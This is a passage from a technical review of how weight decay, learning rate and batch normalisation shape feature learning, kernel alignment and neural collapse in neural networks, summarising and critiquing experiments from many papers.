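The size of the gradient has dropped out. If the gradients become smaller, decay shortens the weights, which makes the gradients larger again until the turn returns to 0.01. What the gradient does affect is the final length, since r⁴ = η‖g‖²/(2λ). The learning rate and weight decay pull this length in opposite directions, but they affect the turn only through their product. (Van Laarhoven prints the effective learning rate at balance as √(η/λ), but the paper's own formulas give √(ηλ).)

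Here is the approach to balance for these settings, with ‖g‖ = 1 throughout, from a short and a long start:

| Step | Length (short start) | Turn (short start) | Length (long start) | Turn (long start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 10.00 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 2.09 | 0.023 | 9.52 | 0.0011 |
| 10,000 | 3.05 | 0.011 | 6.16 | 0.0026 |
| 20,000 | 3.15 | 0.010 | 4.10 | 0.0060 |
| 40,000 | 3.16 | 0.010 | 3.19 | 0.0098 |

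Short weights lengthen quickly because their gradients are large, but long weights shrink only through weight decay, which takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. In this example, shrinking takes about 100 passes through CIFAR-10, so an ordinary training run could spend much of its time out of balance. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) therefore predicts the turn from the whole history of a run, including its initialisation and the warmup steps, when the learning rate is still rising.

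*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved under stated assumptions that the weight length and the turn both converge to their predicted values. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) checked the balance in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The ratio of gradient length to weight length initially differed between layers, but soon settled at the predicted √(2λ/η) in all of them. With a schedule that lowered the learning rate towards zero, the predicted ratio rose sharply at the end of training, and the layers' actual ratios lagged behind it.

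In *Rotational Equilibrium*, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) tested whether the turning of the weights explains the benefits of weight decay. They replaced decay with an optimiser that keeps the length of each neuron's weights fixed and turns them by the predicted angle. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 reached 92.2% test accuracy with ordinary AdamW, 91.1% without decay and 92.4% with the new optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) applies the same idea by setting the length of the weights and the relative step size directly.

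### Decay as a learning-rate schedule

In a fully scale-invariant network, multiplying the weights by 1 − ηλ has the same effect on their direction as dividing the learning rate by (1 − ηλ)². Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, used this to prove that training with weight decay and a constant learning rate is equivalent to training with no decay and an exponentially growing learning rate. For the settings above, without momentum, the learning rate would grow by about 4% per epoch, or fiftyfold in 100 epochs. With momentum, it would grow faster. Li and Arora trained a 32-layer residual network with a learning rate that rose by 48% per epoch. Its weights grew exponentially, but the ratio of their squared length to the learning rate stayed constant.

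Li, Lyu and Arora call the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. From their experiments, they conjecture that after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ), a normalised network reaches a state that depends only on this product. If so, a large initial learning rate has no lasting effect of its own. Consistent with this, they found that small learning rates could perform equally well.

### When the balance is unstable

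Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, give an exact formula for how the effective learning rate changes from one step to the next. Let a = 1 − ηλ and Φ = η/(a‖w‖²), which is almost exactly the effective learning rate. With constant η and λ, each step changes Φ to

Φ / [a² (1 + Φ²‖g‖²)]

Weight decay raises Φ through the factor 1/a², while growth in the length of the weights lowers it through the term in brackets. In an exactly solved regression model with no batch noise, the point where these effects cancel is unstable, and small disturbances grow by a factor of √(1 + a − a²) per step. For ηλ = 0.00005, disturbances would take about 40,000 steps to grow by a factor of e, so many training runs would end before the instability mattered.

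The same model has an exact cycle in which the weights alternate between two directions, 0.005 radians on either side of the correct one. They turn by 0.01 radians at every step, as the balance formula predicts, but get no closer to the correct direction.

Amin and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate at every step to hold the schedule's contribution, which is 1/a² for constant settings, at a chosen value. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest when this value was 1 and fell by more than 20 points when it was 2% higher or lower. A 2% change is larger than it sounds because it compounds. A factor of 1.02 per step would multiply the effective learning rate by about seven in 100 steps if the weights did not lengthen in response.

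Strong decay can also cause sudden jumps in the loss. Under scale invariance, the curvature with respect to w scales as 1/‖w‖², so as a layer's weights shrink, its curvature can rise above the stability threshold 2/η even if it started well below. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, calculate the weight norm at which this happens for each layer. When they increased weight decay in fully connected networks on MNIST, the loss spiked in networks with batch or layer normalisation but not in otherwise identical networks without it. Unlike in the catapult, training becomes stable again only after large gradients have made the weights grow.

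### Two routes to feature learning

Shrinking the weights of an unnormalised network makes its tangent kernel smaller, but weights that feed a normalised layer contribute more to the kernel as they shrink. *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (Dukler, Gu and Montúfar, 2020) derives the second effect for weight normalisation, which divides each neuron's weights by their length. The part of the kernel that comes from the direction of the weights is inversely proportional to their squared length, while the part that comes from the learned scale factors, or gains, does not depend on that length.

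| | Two layers, no normalisation | Weights before batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Output when these weights halve | A quarter | Unchanged |
| Their part of the kernel when they halve | A quarter | Four times as large |
| Share of the target left unfitted because of decay | 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) | None |
| How decay leads to new features | The leftover error reshapes the kernel | The weights keep turning |
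| Time scale in steps | 1/(ηλ) | 1/(ηλ) |

The larger kernel and the higher effective learning rate are two descriptions of the same change, because gradient steps move the output at a rate proportional to ηK, and K contains the factor 1/‖w‖². The features change only when the weights change direction, so a change in the kernel's overall size is not feature learning.

Weight decay keeps the weights changing direction. Suppose a layer is in balance, so that the length of its weight vector stays constant, and its gradient steps are unrelated to its starting weights. Decay multiplies what remains of the starting weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the cosine between the current and starting directions falls as e^(−ηλt). With the settings above, the cosine is 0.37 after 20,000 steps, an angle of 68 degrees. A linearisation at the starting weights could hardly describe the network by then.

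Without weight decay, the weights turn by a smaller and smaller angle at each step. If ‖g‖ stays constant, this angle approaches 1/√(2t) at step t, whatever the learning rate, because a higher learning rate lengthens the steps and the weights in the same proportion. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss of dependence on the learning rate. So in a normalised network, the learning rate has a lasting effect on how fast the weights turn only if there is some weight decay.

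Some evidence goes against the simple claim that decay enlarges the kernel. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), trained ResNet-18 networks on Tiny-ImageNet and measured the size of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights. The square of this size is the average diagonal entry of the tangent kernel, summed over classes. The gradient's size fell steadily as ηλ increased, while test error was lowest at an intermediate value of ηλ. This may be because decay also shrinks the last layer and the gains, which lowers the scale of the output and therefore of the whole kernel. The increase in the table applies only if everything outside the normalised weights stays the same.

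### Parts of the network that are not scale-free

The last layer has no normalisation after it, so the size of its weights affects the output, and weight decay can leave an error there. In a ResNet-50, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi found that this layer's weights rotated more slowly than the formula predicts, while all the scale-invariant layers matched the formula. Van Laarhoven notes that with ReLU activations, rescaling the gains in one layer makes no difference if the next layer is normalised, so decay effectively constrains only the last set of gains.

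Gains and biases change at a speed that depends on η rather than on ηλ. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates but the same product ηλ. The predicted turn was the same, but accuracy differed considerably. At the lowest learning rates the gains and biases barely changed, and at the highest they changed so fast that accuracy fell. The learning rate also affected the turn before the networks reached balance. Two networks with the same ηλ may therefore learn different features.

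The balance also depends on the optimiser. In the table, β is the fraction of the previous running average or update that carries over to the next step. The last column uses β = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.00005.

| Optimiser | Turn per step at balance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | √(2ηλ) | 0.010 |
| SGD with momentum | √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) | 0.0073 |
| AdamW | √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)) | 0.0023 |
| Adam with coupled decay | Proportional to (η²λ)^(1/3) | Depends on the gradients |

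The smaller values do not necessarily mean slower learning, because momentum makes successive turns point in similar directions. With coupled decay in Adam, the turn depends on the size of the gradients, so layers with different gradients turn at different speeds. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi measured a thirtyfold range in turning speed between layers, and accuracy was about half a point lower than with AdamW. Forcing the layers to turn at equal speeds roughly closed this gap.

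Adam's updates are not exactly at right angles to the weights either. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) shows that how far an update turns the weights then depends on the update's size and angle, as well as on the learning rate and the length of the weights. Longer weights slow Adam less than SGD, because Adam's effective learning rate falls as 1/‖w‖ instead of 1/‖w‖².

### Turning and learning

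If the weights turn by 0.01 radians per step, how far they get from their starting point depends on the directions of the turns. If every turn continues in the same direction, the weights reach a right angle to their starting point after 157 steps. If the turns are random, the weights are only about 68 degrees away after 20,000 steps. In the two-step cycle of Amin and colleagues, they return to their starting point every two steps.

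How much a weight change alters a layer's features also depends on the layer's inputs. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues write the relative change in a layer's output as the relative change in its weights multiplied by an alignment ratio. This ratio is the alignment of the weight change with the inputs divided by the alignment of the weights with the inputs. In the language models they trained, the ratio started at a high value that depended on the width and soon fell to about 1. The same relative weight change therefore changed the features more at the start of training than later. Image classifiers may follow a different pattern.

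The weights can also turn too fast for the network to learn anything. Gradients of pure noise would produce the same falling cosine calculated above. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained scale-invariant ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the length of the weights fixed. At the highest effective learning rates, the weights moved much as in a random walk, and accuracy stayed at chance.

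## Experiments that vary the learning rate

Since weights can turn too slowly as well as too fast, test accuracy should peak at some learning rate in between. If feature learning is behind the good accuracy, richness should peak there as well. Nam and colleagues found both peaks at the same rate when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Learning rate | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR (lower = richer) |
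|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 66.3% | 0.053 ± 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 78.3% | 0.025 ± 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 74.5% | 0.039 ± 0.007 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across repeated runs. All three networks fitted their training data perfectly, so underfitting does not explain the 12-point gap in test accuracy. Underfitting did explain part of the gap for Chizat and colleagues' lazy VGG-11.

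The differences in richness are small. If all features were equally strong, these values of D_LR would correspond to about 112, 105 and 108 features for 100 classes. Frozen random features, which score around 0.5, would correspond to about 400, so none of the three networks was lazy. Nam and colleagues also plotted how many features each network used, and only the network with the lowest learning rate used clearly more than 100. The other two used the minimum, although their accuracies differ by almost four points.

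The gap in D_LR between learning rates 0.05 and 0.2 is less than twice the standard deviation expected for a difference between two single runs. Two unrelated rankings of three networks would also agree one time in six. The sweep is therefore weak evidence for a link between richness and accuracy.

Changing the learning rate also changed how much weight decay shrank the initial weights. For another ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-100, Nam and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.00005, momentum of 0.9 and 400 epochs, with the learning rate divided by five every 60 epochs. If the sweep used the same settings, weight decay would have shrunk the initial weights' contribution to about 93% of its original size at the lowest learning rate, 48% at the middle rate and 5% at the highest. In that case, the network that kept the least of its initial weights was neither the richest nor the most accurate.

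### Holding the weights at a fixed length

Sadrtdinov and colleagues kept the effective learning rate constant throughout a run by rescaling the weights to the same length after every step. They also froze the last layer and removed the trainable gains and shifts, so every remaining trainable weight was scale-invariant.

They trained a ResNet-18 of this kind on CIFAR-10 in two phases. The first lasted 200 epochs at a constant learning rate, which they varied. In the second, they either trained for another 200 epochs at a low rate or averaged the weights from several successive epochs. The first phase fell into three ranges, which Kodryan and colleagues had described in 2022. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the middle range has two parts:

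| First learning rate | First phase | After a second phase at a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Training converges, with better accuracy at higher rates | No improvement |
| Middle, lower part | The loss levels off above its minimum | Best accuracy, whichever low rate follows |
| Middle, upper part | The loss levels off at a higher value | Worse accuracy, which depends on the low rate |
| High | Accuracy stays at chance | Sometimes better than training from scratch at the same low rate |

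The best final networks came from learning rates in a narrow range just above the convergence threshold, which is the highest constant rate at which the network fits its training data. These networks fitted the data poorly during the first phase. Weight averaging also worked best in this range.

The threshold depends on how long training lasts. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues trained networks at constant rates near the threshold for up to 20,000 epochs, some that had not converged in 200 epochs did converge, and reached about the same accuracy as the two-phase runs that had started at the same rates. But convergence time rose so steeply with the learning rate that the researchers think no constant rate could reach the best two-phase accuracy in a realistic time.

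Starting with too high a learning rate did little permanent harm if the rate came down gradually. When the initial rate was in the upper part of the middle range, an extra 200 epochs in the best band restored almost all the lost accuracy. Most practical schedules pass through this band because they lower the learning rate in stages.

The first phase of training largely determined a network's final weights. When the first phase used a learning rate in the best range, networks that finished at different low rates had similar weights, and the error stayed low along the straight line between them. When the first phase used a higher rate, the finished networks were further apart, with a region of high training error between them.

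The results mostly carried over to ordinary training, with momentum, weight decay of 0.0005, random crops and flips, and weights free to change length. A ResNet-18 that started with a learning rate in the best band reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as high as with a standard schedule. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and somewhat weaker in a small vision transformer. The threshold was harder to locate because random crops and flips kept networks with low rates from converging. Sadrtdinov and colleagues placed it near the rate that gave the best accuracy after the first phase, which makes "just above the threshold" less precise.

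### Which patterns a network learns

An older explanation of why large learning rates help is based on the order in which networks learn different patterns. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 was more accurate on both training and validation images until epoch 60, when the learning rate of the 0.1 network dropped and that network moved ahead.

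To explain this, Li and colleagues built a dataset with two kinds of pattern, noisy and clean. A linear classifier can separate the classes using the noisy patterns, but needs many examples to do so accurately. The clean patterns come in only three variants, so a few examples are enough to learn them, but the variants lie close together and no linear classifier can separate them. In a simplified version of the result, 20% of examples contain only a noisy pattern, 20% only a clean one, and 60% both.

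At a low learning rate, the network memorises the clean patterns first. It can then classify the examples that contain both clean and noisy patterns, so these examples contribute little to further learning. The network has to learn the noisy patterns from the remaining 20%. At a high learning rate, noise in the updates hides the small differences between the clean variants, so the network learns the noisy patterns first, from 80% of the examples. It learns the clean patterns after the rate drops. Li and colleagues proved this for a two-layer network whose kernel changes during training.

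In one experiment, researchers added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images that a network could easily memorise. With a low initial learning rate, the network memorised the patch immediately and became less accurate on unmodified images. With a high initial rate, it did not learn the patch until the rate dropped.

The claim that large steps lead to sparse features goes back to *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023), which reported that when a large learning rate keeps the loss hovering at a constant level, the network eventually finds solutions with sparse hidden-layer activations. Other researchers also found that sparsity increased with the learning rate.

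Sadrtdinov and colleagues revised both claims. They first built a dataset in which each example consists of 16 pairs of numbers, and any one pair is enough to identify the class. They call the pairs features, but these are patterns in the input rather than hidden activations. They trained small fully connected networks on 512 examples, with 50 runs at each learning rate. To find out which pairs a network relied on, they tested it on examples where only one pair indicated the class and the others lay on the boundary between classes.

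At low learning rates, the networks relied on all 16 pairs about equally and learned none of them reliably. Near the convergence threshold, they began to specialise, and accuracy on one pair became much higher than on the rest. Specialisation was strongest in the range of rates that gave the best final accuracy, and it persisted after further training at a low rate. At still higher rates, accuracy fell on every pair. Sparsity, in the sense of relying on few pairs, therefore peaks and then declines as the learning rate rises, whereas earlier work found a steady increase. The results may differ partly because the earlier work measured sparsity in hidden neurons.

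Specialisation and accuracy peaked at the same learning rate, but this does not prove that one caused the other. A network that had learned all 16 pairs well would have been at least as accurate as one that relied on a single pair.

For real images, Sadrtdinov and colleagues used spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly colours vary across a picture. They split each test image into a constant background colour and bands of low, middle and high frequency, then tested the networks on images containing one band at a time. At low learning rates, a ResNet-18 did about equally well on the different bands, though slightly better on the background colour and low frequencies. In the best range of learning rates, it did much better on middle frequencies (9 to 24 oscillations across a CIFAR-10 image) than on the others. Earlier studies had linked middle frequencies to accuracy and robustness.

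The networks seem to have favoured a more complex pattern when it was more useful. This conflicts with a simple reading of Li and colleagues' theory, in which a high learning rate favours whichever pattern is easiest to fit.

The frequency result varies between architectures. A small convolutional network showed no strong preference for middle frequencies, although its accuracy on them also peaked in the best band of learning rates. Vision transformers appeared to prefer low frequencies until Sadrtdinov and colleagues lowered the start of the middle-frequency band from 9 oscillations to 5 or 3. The test measures accuracy on filtered images, so a network might score higher simply because it classifies ordinary images better. Neither test measures how much the tangent kernel changed.

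### Alignment with the labels

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, tested whether the kernel lines up better with the labels at the edge of stability. They measured

alignment = yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖)

where y is the vector of training labels and K is the kernel on the training images. This is the cosine between K and the matrix yyᵀ, and it equals 1 when the labels are the only pattern in the kernel.

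In one experiment, a fully connected network, a vision transformer, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-20 were trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Each architecture started from the same weights at every learning rate and trained with squared loss on the full training set. All runs stopped at roughly the same training loss, so higher rates could not do better simply by reaching a lower loss. In every architecture, higher learning rates produced better alignment, with the labels lining up more with the kernel's leading eigenvectors.

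Alignment improved mostly while sharpness was falling. Between steps 72 and 120 in the fully connected network at η = 0.1, alignment rose by 0.057 during the 12 steps when sharpness was falling and fell by 0.015 during the other 36, when sharpness was rising.

A two-layer linear network shows why. Its kernel is approximately

K = c² XᵀX + vvᵀ

where the columns of X are the training inputs, c is the size of the second layer's weights, and v lists the first layer's output for each example. Once the network roughly fits the data, v points along y. Jiang and colleagues proved that when the sharpness falls from above 2/η, c² shrinks while ‖v‖² grows. The growth comes from a term proportional to η², which disappears when steps are tiny.

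Suppose XᵀX has eigenvalue 10 in a direction almost unrelated to the labels and 1 in the direction of the labels. With c² = 1 and ‖v‖² = 4, the kernel's eigenvalues are 10 and 5, and its alignment is 5/√(10² + 5²) = 0.45. If c² falls to 0.5 and ‖v‖² grows to 6, the eigenvalues become 5 and 6.5, and alignment rises to 0.79. The largest eigenvalue has fallen from 10 to 6.5, but it is now in the direction of the labels.

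Jiang and colleagues also tested the role of sharpness more directly by replacing gradient descent with a continuous-time path that follows the average of the oscillating weights. On this path, the learning rate affects only the speed and a penalty on sharpness. Higher learning rates still gave better alignment, and removing the penalty partway through training reduced alignment. This is stronger evidence than a learning-rate sweep alone, because it separates the effect of reducing sharpness from the effect of taking larger steps.

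The link to test performance is much weaker. In one comparison that held the learning rate η times the number of steps constant, the test loss was 1.211 at η = 0.8 and 1.199 at η = 1.2, a difference of 1%. Alignment is also calculated from the training labels, so it cannot show by itself whether a kernel has learned a general rule or adapted to the particular training examples.

The result also depends on how features are measured. In 2023, Libin Zhu and colleagues linked catapults to better features, using a measure based on gradients with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. Jiang and colleagues computed both this measure and the alignment of the tangent kernel, which is based on the weight gradients, in a two-layer linear network. At the edge of stability, the kernel alignment jumped, but the input-based measure did not rise noticeably.

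Earlier theory predicted that very wide networks with standard initial weights would learn almost no features at stable learning rates and would become unstable in training at higher ones. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) finds that cross-entropy loss allows an intermediate range of learning rates in which the outputs grow without limit but the gradients and hidden activations stay stable. This helps explain why such networks still learn features in practice.

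### Which training images benefit

Better alignment across the whole training set can hide losses on some images. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied this by splitting a training run in two. They trained a fully connected network to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared loss and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached 2/η = 200, one copy of the network continued at the same learning rate and stayed at the edge of stability. The other continued at half the rate, which raised its threshold to 400 and let its sharpness grow again.

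The training set included four groups of 50 images:

- typical images, close to the average of their class
- boundary images, whose nearest neighbours came about equally from both classes
- outliers, which Kwag and colleagues made by pushing images away from the opposite class
- typical images with the wrong label

The copies of the network were compared at equal values of the learning rate η times the number of steps. The copy at the edge of stability fitted the outliers and mislabelled images faster, but the typical and boundary images more slowly.

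A group benefited if its gradient pointed along the sharpest direction of the loss and stayed large. Kwag and colleagues tested both conditions. When they moved each outlier the same distance in a random direction, the outliers lost most of their advantage because their gradients no longer lined up with the sharpest direction. When they switched to cross-entropy, the outliers' gradients shrank as the network became confident about them, and only the mislabelled images still benefited.

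In the cross-entropy experiment, staying at the edge of stability helped the network memorise wrong labels, which complicates the idea that large learning rates lead networks to learn useful features. However, each group was a tiny part of the training set, and the trade-off weakened as the number of classes grew.

Whether this selectivity helps on new images seems to depend on which group controls the sharpest direction. When boundary images controlled it, the copy at the edge of stability better resisted small, deliberately misleading changes to test images near the boundary. When outliers controlled it, that copy resisted these changes less well but had lower loss on extreme outliers it had not trained on. Each comparison comes from a single run.

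### Noise, sharpness and training time

A learning-rate sweep can't show that rich features caused high accuracy, because noise, sharpness and training progress also change with the learning rate and could each affect accuracy directly.

Li and colleagues' theory attributes the benefit of a high learning rate to noise. They proved that a network with a low learning rate does just as well as one with a high learning rate if noise is added before its activations and later reduced. This also worked in their experiments. Some effects still appear without batch noise, which is removed by computing each gradient on the full training set. Under this condition, Jiang and colleagues found better alignment, and Kwag and colleagues found selective learning.

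Full-batch training does not remove the effect of the learning rate on sharpness. Many researchers have argued that flatter solutions generalise better, and if so, a large learning rate could improve accuracy by limiting sharpness, whatever happened to the features. Sadrtdinov and colleagues checked this after the second phase, comparing networks at the same training loss. Some networks from different first phases had similar test errors, although their sharpness differed by almost a factor of two. They found no direct relationship overall. (Their measure of sharpness was the average size of the batch gradients, not the largest curvature.)

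Sharpness at a single point may be the wrong quantity for predicting generalisation. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, note that flat solutions can generalise badly and sharp ones well. At large constant learning rates, the weights may keep moving within a bounded set instead of settling. Tuci and colleagues prove a bound on the worst generalisation gap within this set. The bound depends on the set's effective dimension, which they calculate from all the curvatures of the loss rather than just the largest. Their theory may explain good accuracy at large learning rates without referring to features.

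Training time is the easiest of these factors to control, but the results depend on how researchers control it. Nam and colleagues' three networks all reached 100% training accuracy, but they may have been at different stages of training, since weights can keep changing long after a network fits its data. Researchers can compare progress more fairly by holding the learning rate times the number of steps constant, but then the runs with lower rates get more steps. If they stop the runs at equal loss instead, both the number of steps and its product with the learning rate can differ between runs.

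Not every gain from starting at a large learning rate should be credited to features learned at that rate. In experiments by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, networks trained at the highest rates stayed at chance accuracy throughout the first phase. When training continued at a low rate, they could still end up more accurate than networks trained at that low rate from the start. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that the first phase left some groups of weights with much smaller norms than others, which gave those groups a higher effective learning rate in the second phase.

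## Experiments that vary weight decay and batch normalisation

Researchers can vary weight decay while holding the learning rate fixed, which avoids some of the complications of a learning-rate sweep. Nam and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Weight decay (relative to η) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR (lower = richer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93.5% | 0.050 ± 0.003 |
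| 0.0001 | 100% | 94.1% | 0.015 ± 0.003 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 94.8% | 0.003 ± 0.001 |

The learning rate was 0.05, so λ itself was apparently 0.000005 for the weaker decay and 0.00005 for the stronger.

Richness and accuracy rose together, and this time the differences in D_LR were much larger than the spread between runs. D_LR fell by a factor of 17, but test accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. That gain is typical for weight decay, since D'Angelo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one to two points on ImageNet.

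The features also changed less than the factor of 17 suggests. If all features were equally strong, the three values of D_LR would correspond to 11.1, 10.3 and 10.06 features for ten classes, compared with about 40 for frozen random features. The network without decay was therefore already rich, and Nam and colleagues conclude that weight decay is not the main cause of low-rank features. Because all the networks in the sweep were rich, it can't show what happens when decay moves a lazy network into the rich regime.

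Within this range, accuracy does not seem to depend on a particular value of D_LR. In a separate comparison of architectures, Nam and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that also reached 94.8%, but with a D_LR of 0.026, almost nine times that of the most accurate network in the decay sweep.

The timing is also odd if the cause is the slow process that Pracher and colleagues describe, in which decay leaves an error that reshapes the kernel. Most of the fall in D_LR came with the weaker decay. If these runs followed the 200-epoch schedule that Nam and colleagues list for another ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10, the weaker decay would have shrunk the contribution of the initial weights by only about 7%, and the process would hardly have begun. Perhaps a network can lose the equivalent of one superfluous feature long before the process is complete.

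Measurements of the tangent kernel might have helped here. Pracher and colleagues cite an image-classification study by Zheng and colleagues in which the kernel changed substantially before a delayed rise in test accuracy. They add that such results show that features changed but do not identify the cause.

### Neural collapse needs weight decay in practice

D_LR is close to zero under neural collapse, so the sweep may only show that decay brings a network closer to collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*. They planned 3,888 training runs with two small convolutional networks (ResNet-9 and VGG-9) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (the clothing images) and CIFAR-10, using six optimisers, each with three learning rates, six momentum values and six decay strengths. The analysis covers only the roughly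 2,500 runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy.

Stronger decay generally brought the networks closer to collapse, until it was too strong for them to fit their training data. Without decay, even very long training did not produce collapse. After 2,000 epochs of SGD without decay on Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-9 had an NC1 of about 0.2, while the best run with decay reached 0.02 in 200 epochs. NC3, here a measure of the mismatch between the last layer's weights and the class means, was about 0.7 without decay and 0.13 with it. Zhao and colleagues do not rule out that networks trained without decay would collapse in the limit of infinite training, as Ji and colleagues had proved for a simplified model.

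Too much decay can also prevent collapse in a network that still trains. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, trained a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST using Adam with coupled decay. Training used cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared loss. Rupa counted a network as collapsed once the variance within classes fell below 1% of the variance between them:

| Weight decay λ | Epochs until collapse |
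|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 380 |
| 0.00005 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | Never |

At the strongest weight decay, the ratio stalled at about 3%, so these networks were close to collapse by ordinary standards. Among the networks that collapsed, a tenfold increase in λ only about halved the time to collapse after the switch to squared loss. Without this switch, when cross-entropy was used throughout, the ratio stayed above 7% for 600 epochs, although training accuracy had been 100% since epoch 10. Studies that use different losses may therefore find that collapse requires different amounts of weight decay.

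### The zero-row-sum test

The usual measures of collapse level off at small positive values, which makes it hard to say whether a network has really collapsed. Zhao and colleagues therefore introduced a simpler test. Let w₁, …, w_K be the last layer's weight vectors for the K classes, and add them up:

s = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K

Under full collapse, s must be zero if the classes are balanced. The class means, measured from their common centre, then add up to zero, and NC3 makes each class's weights proportional to its mean. With three classes, for example, the weight vectors have equal length and point 120 degrees apart, so they cancel out. If s stays large, the network has not fully collapsed, but s can be zero without collapse.

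The sum is also easy to follow through training. For an image with features h, the cross-entropy gradient for the weights of class k is (p_k − y_k)h. Here p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Over all classes, the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the labels, so the gradients add up to zero. Under SGD with decoupled decay, only the decay can change the sum:

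sₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) sₜ

The sum therefore shrinks exponentially, by a factor of e every 1/(ηλ) steps. Without decay, it keeps its random starting value. Zhao and colleagues prove that it also shrinks exponentially with coupled decay. Momentum accumulates the decay there, so when decay is weak the rate is about ηλ/(1 − β), which is ten times ηλ for β = 0.9.

This difference explains one of their more puzzling results. On Fashion-MNIST with standard settings, a ResNet-9 trained by SGD came close to collapse with coupled decay, but with decoupled decay it stayed about as far from collapse as a network trained with AdamW. If the settings were η = 0.0679 and λ = 0.0005, both in the grid, the formula predicts that s falls by 69% over the 200 epochs of decoupled training, and Zhao and colleagues measured a fall of 68.9%. The decoupled network in effect received a tenth of the decay that the coupled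 one did. With stronger decay, it collapsed as fully as the coupled one.

Zhao and colleagues also find that momentum promotes collapse, and conclude that it does more than speed up fitting. Their networks with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9, both trained with λ = 0.005, reached almost the same training loss, but the one with more momentum was much closer to collapse. One likely reason is that, by the same arithmetic, coupled decay is three times as strong at a momentum of 0.9 as at 0.7.

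The test has a serious weakness as a measure of feature learning. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights changes every class's score by the same amount, v · h, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. So s measures a part of the last layer that doesn't affect predictions, and under SGD s shrinks at the same rate however the features change. Across 399 runs of the ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST, the size of s accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3. It was much less closely related to NC1 and NC2, which depend only on the features.

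### Adam and AdamW

Of the optimisers, Adam (coupled decay) and AdamW (decoupled decay) differed most clearly. Both s and NC3 stayed well above their Adam values under AdamW, even when AdamW's λ was several orders of magnitude larger. Unlike the gap for SGD, this one can't be explained by weak decay.

Zhao and colleagues explain the gap using sign descent, a special case of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending only on the sign of its gradient. Suppose a network with ten classes gives each class a probability of 10%. For one image, the gradients are −0.9h for the correct class and 0.1h for each of the other nine, which add up to zero. Where h is positive, the signs of these gradients are one −1 and nine +1s, which add up to 8. Sign descent therefore loses the cancellation that keeps s from growing under SGD.

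Zhao and colleagues worked out the consequences for a last layer that starts from zero weights and trains on fixed, fully collapsed features. With decoupled decay, every step adds the same imbalance, and ‖s‖²/K rises steadily to

(K − 2)² / λ²

Stronger decay lowers this limit, but only because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor. For ten classes, 64% of the last layer's squared weight norm ends up in the part that all classes share, whatever the value of λ.

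With coupled decay, the optimiser adds the decay term to the gradient before taking the sign. Once the weights are large enough, the decay term outweighs the gradient and flips the sign. The sum first grows and then shrinks, and it goes to zero if the learning rate falls to zero on a suitable schedule. (The paper's summary table lists the two sign-descent results the wrong way round.)

Because the proof starts from collapsed features, it can't show that AdamW stops features from collapsing, and the experiments suggest that it doesn't. For each optimiser, Zhao and colleagues picked out the run with the lowest NC3. These are the results for the ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST, where lower values mean stronger collapse:

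| Optimiser | Size of s (scaled) | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.000015 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.00015 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Adam | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
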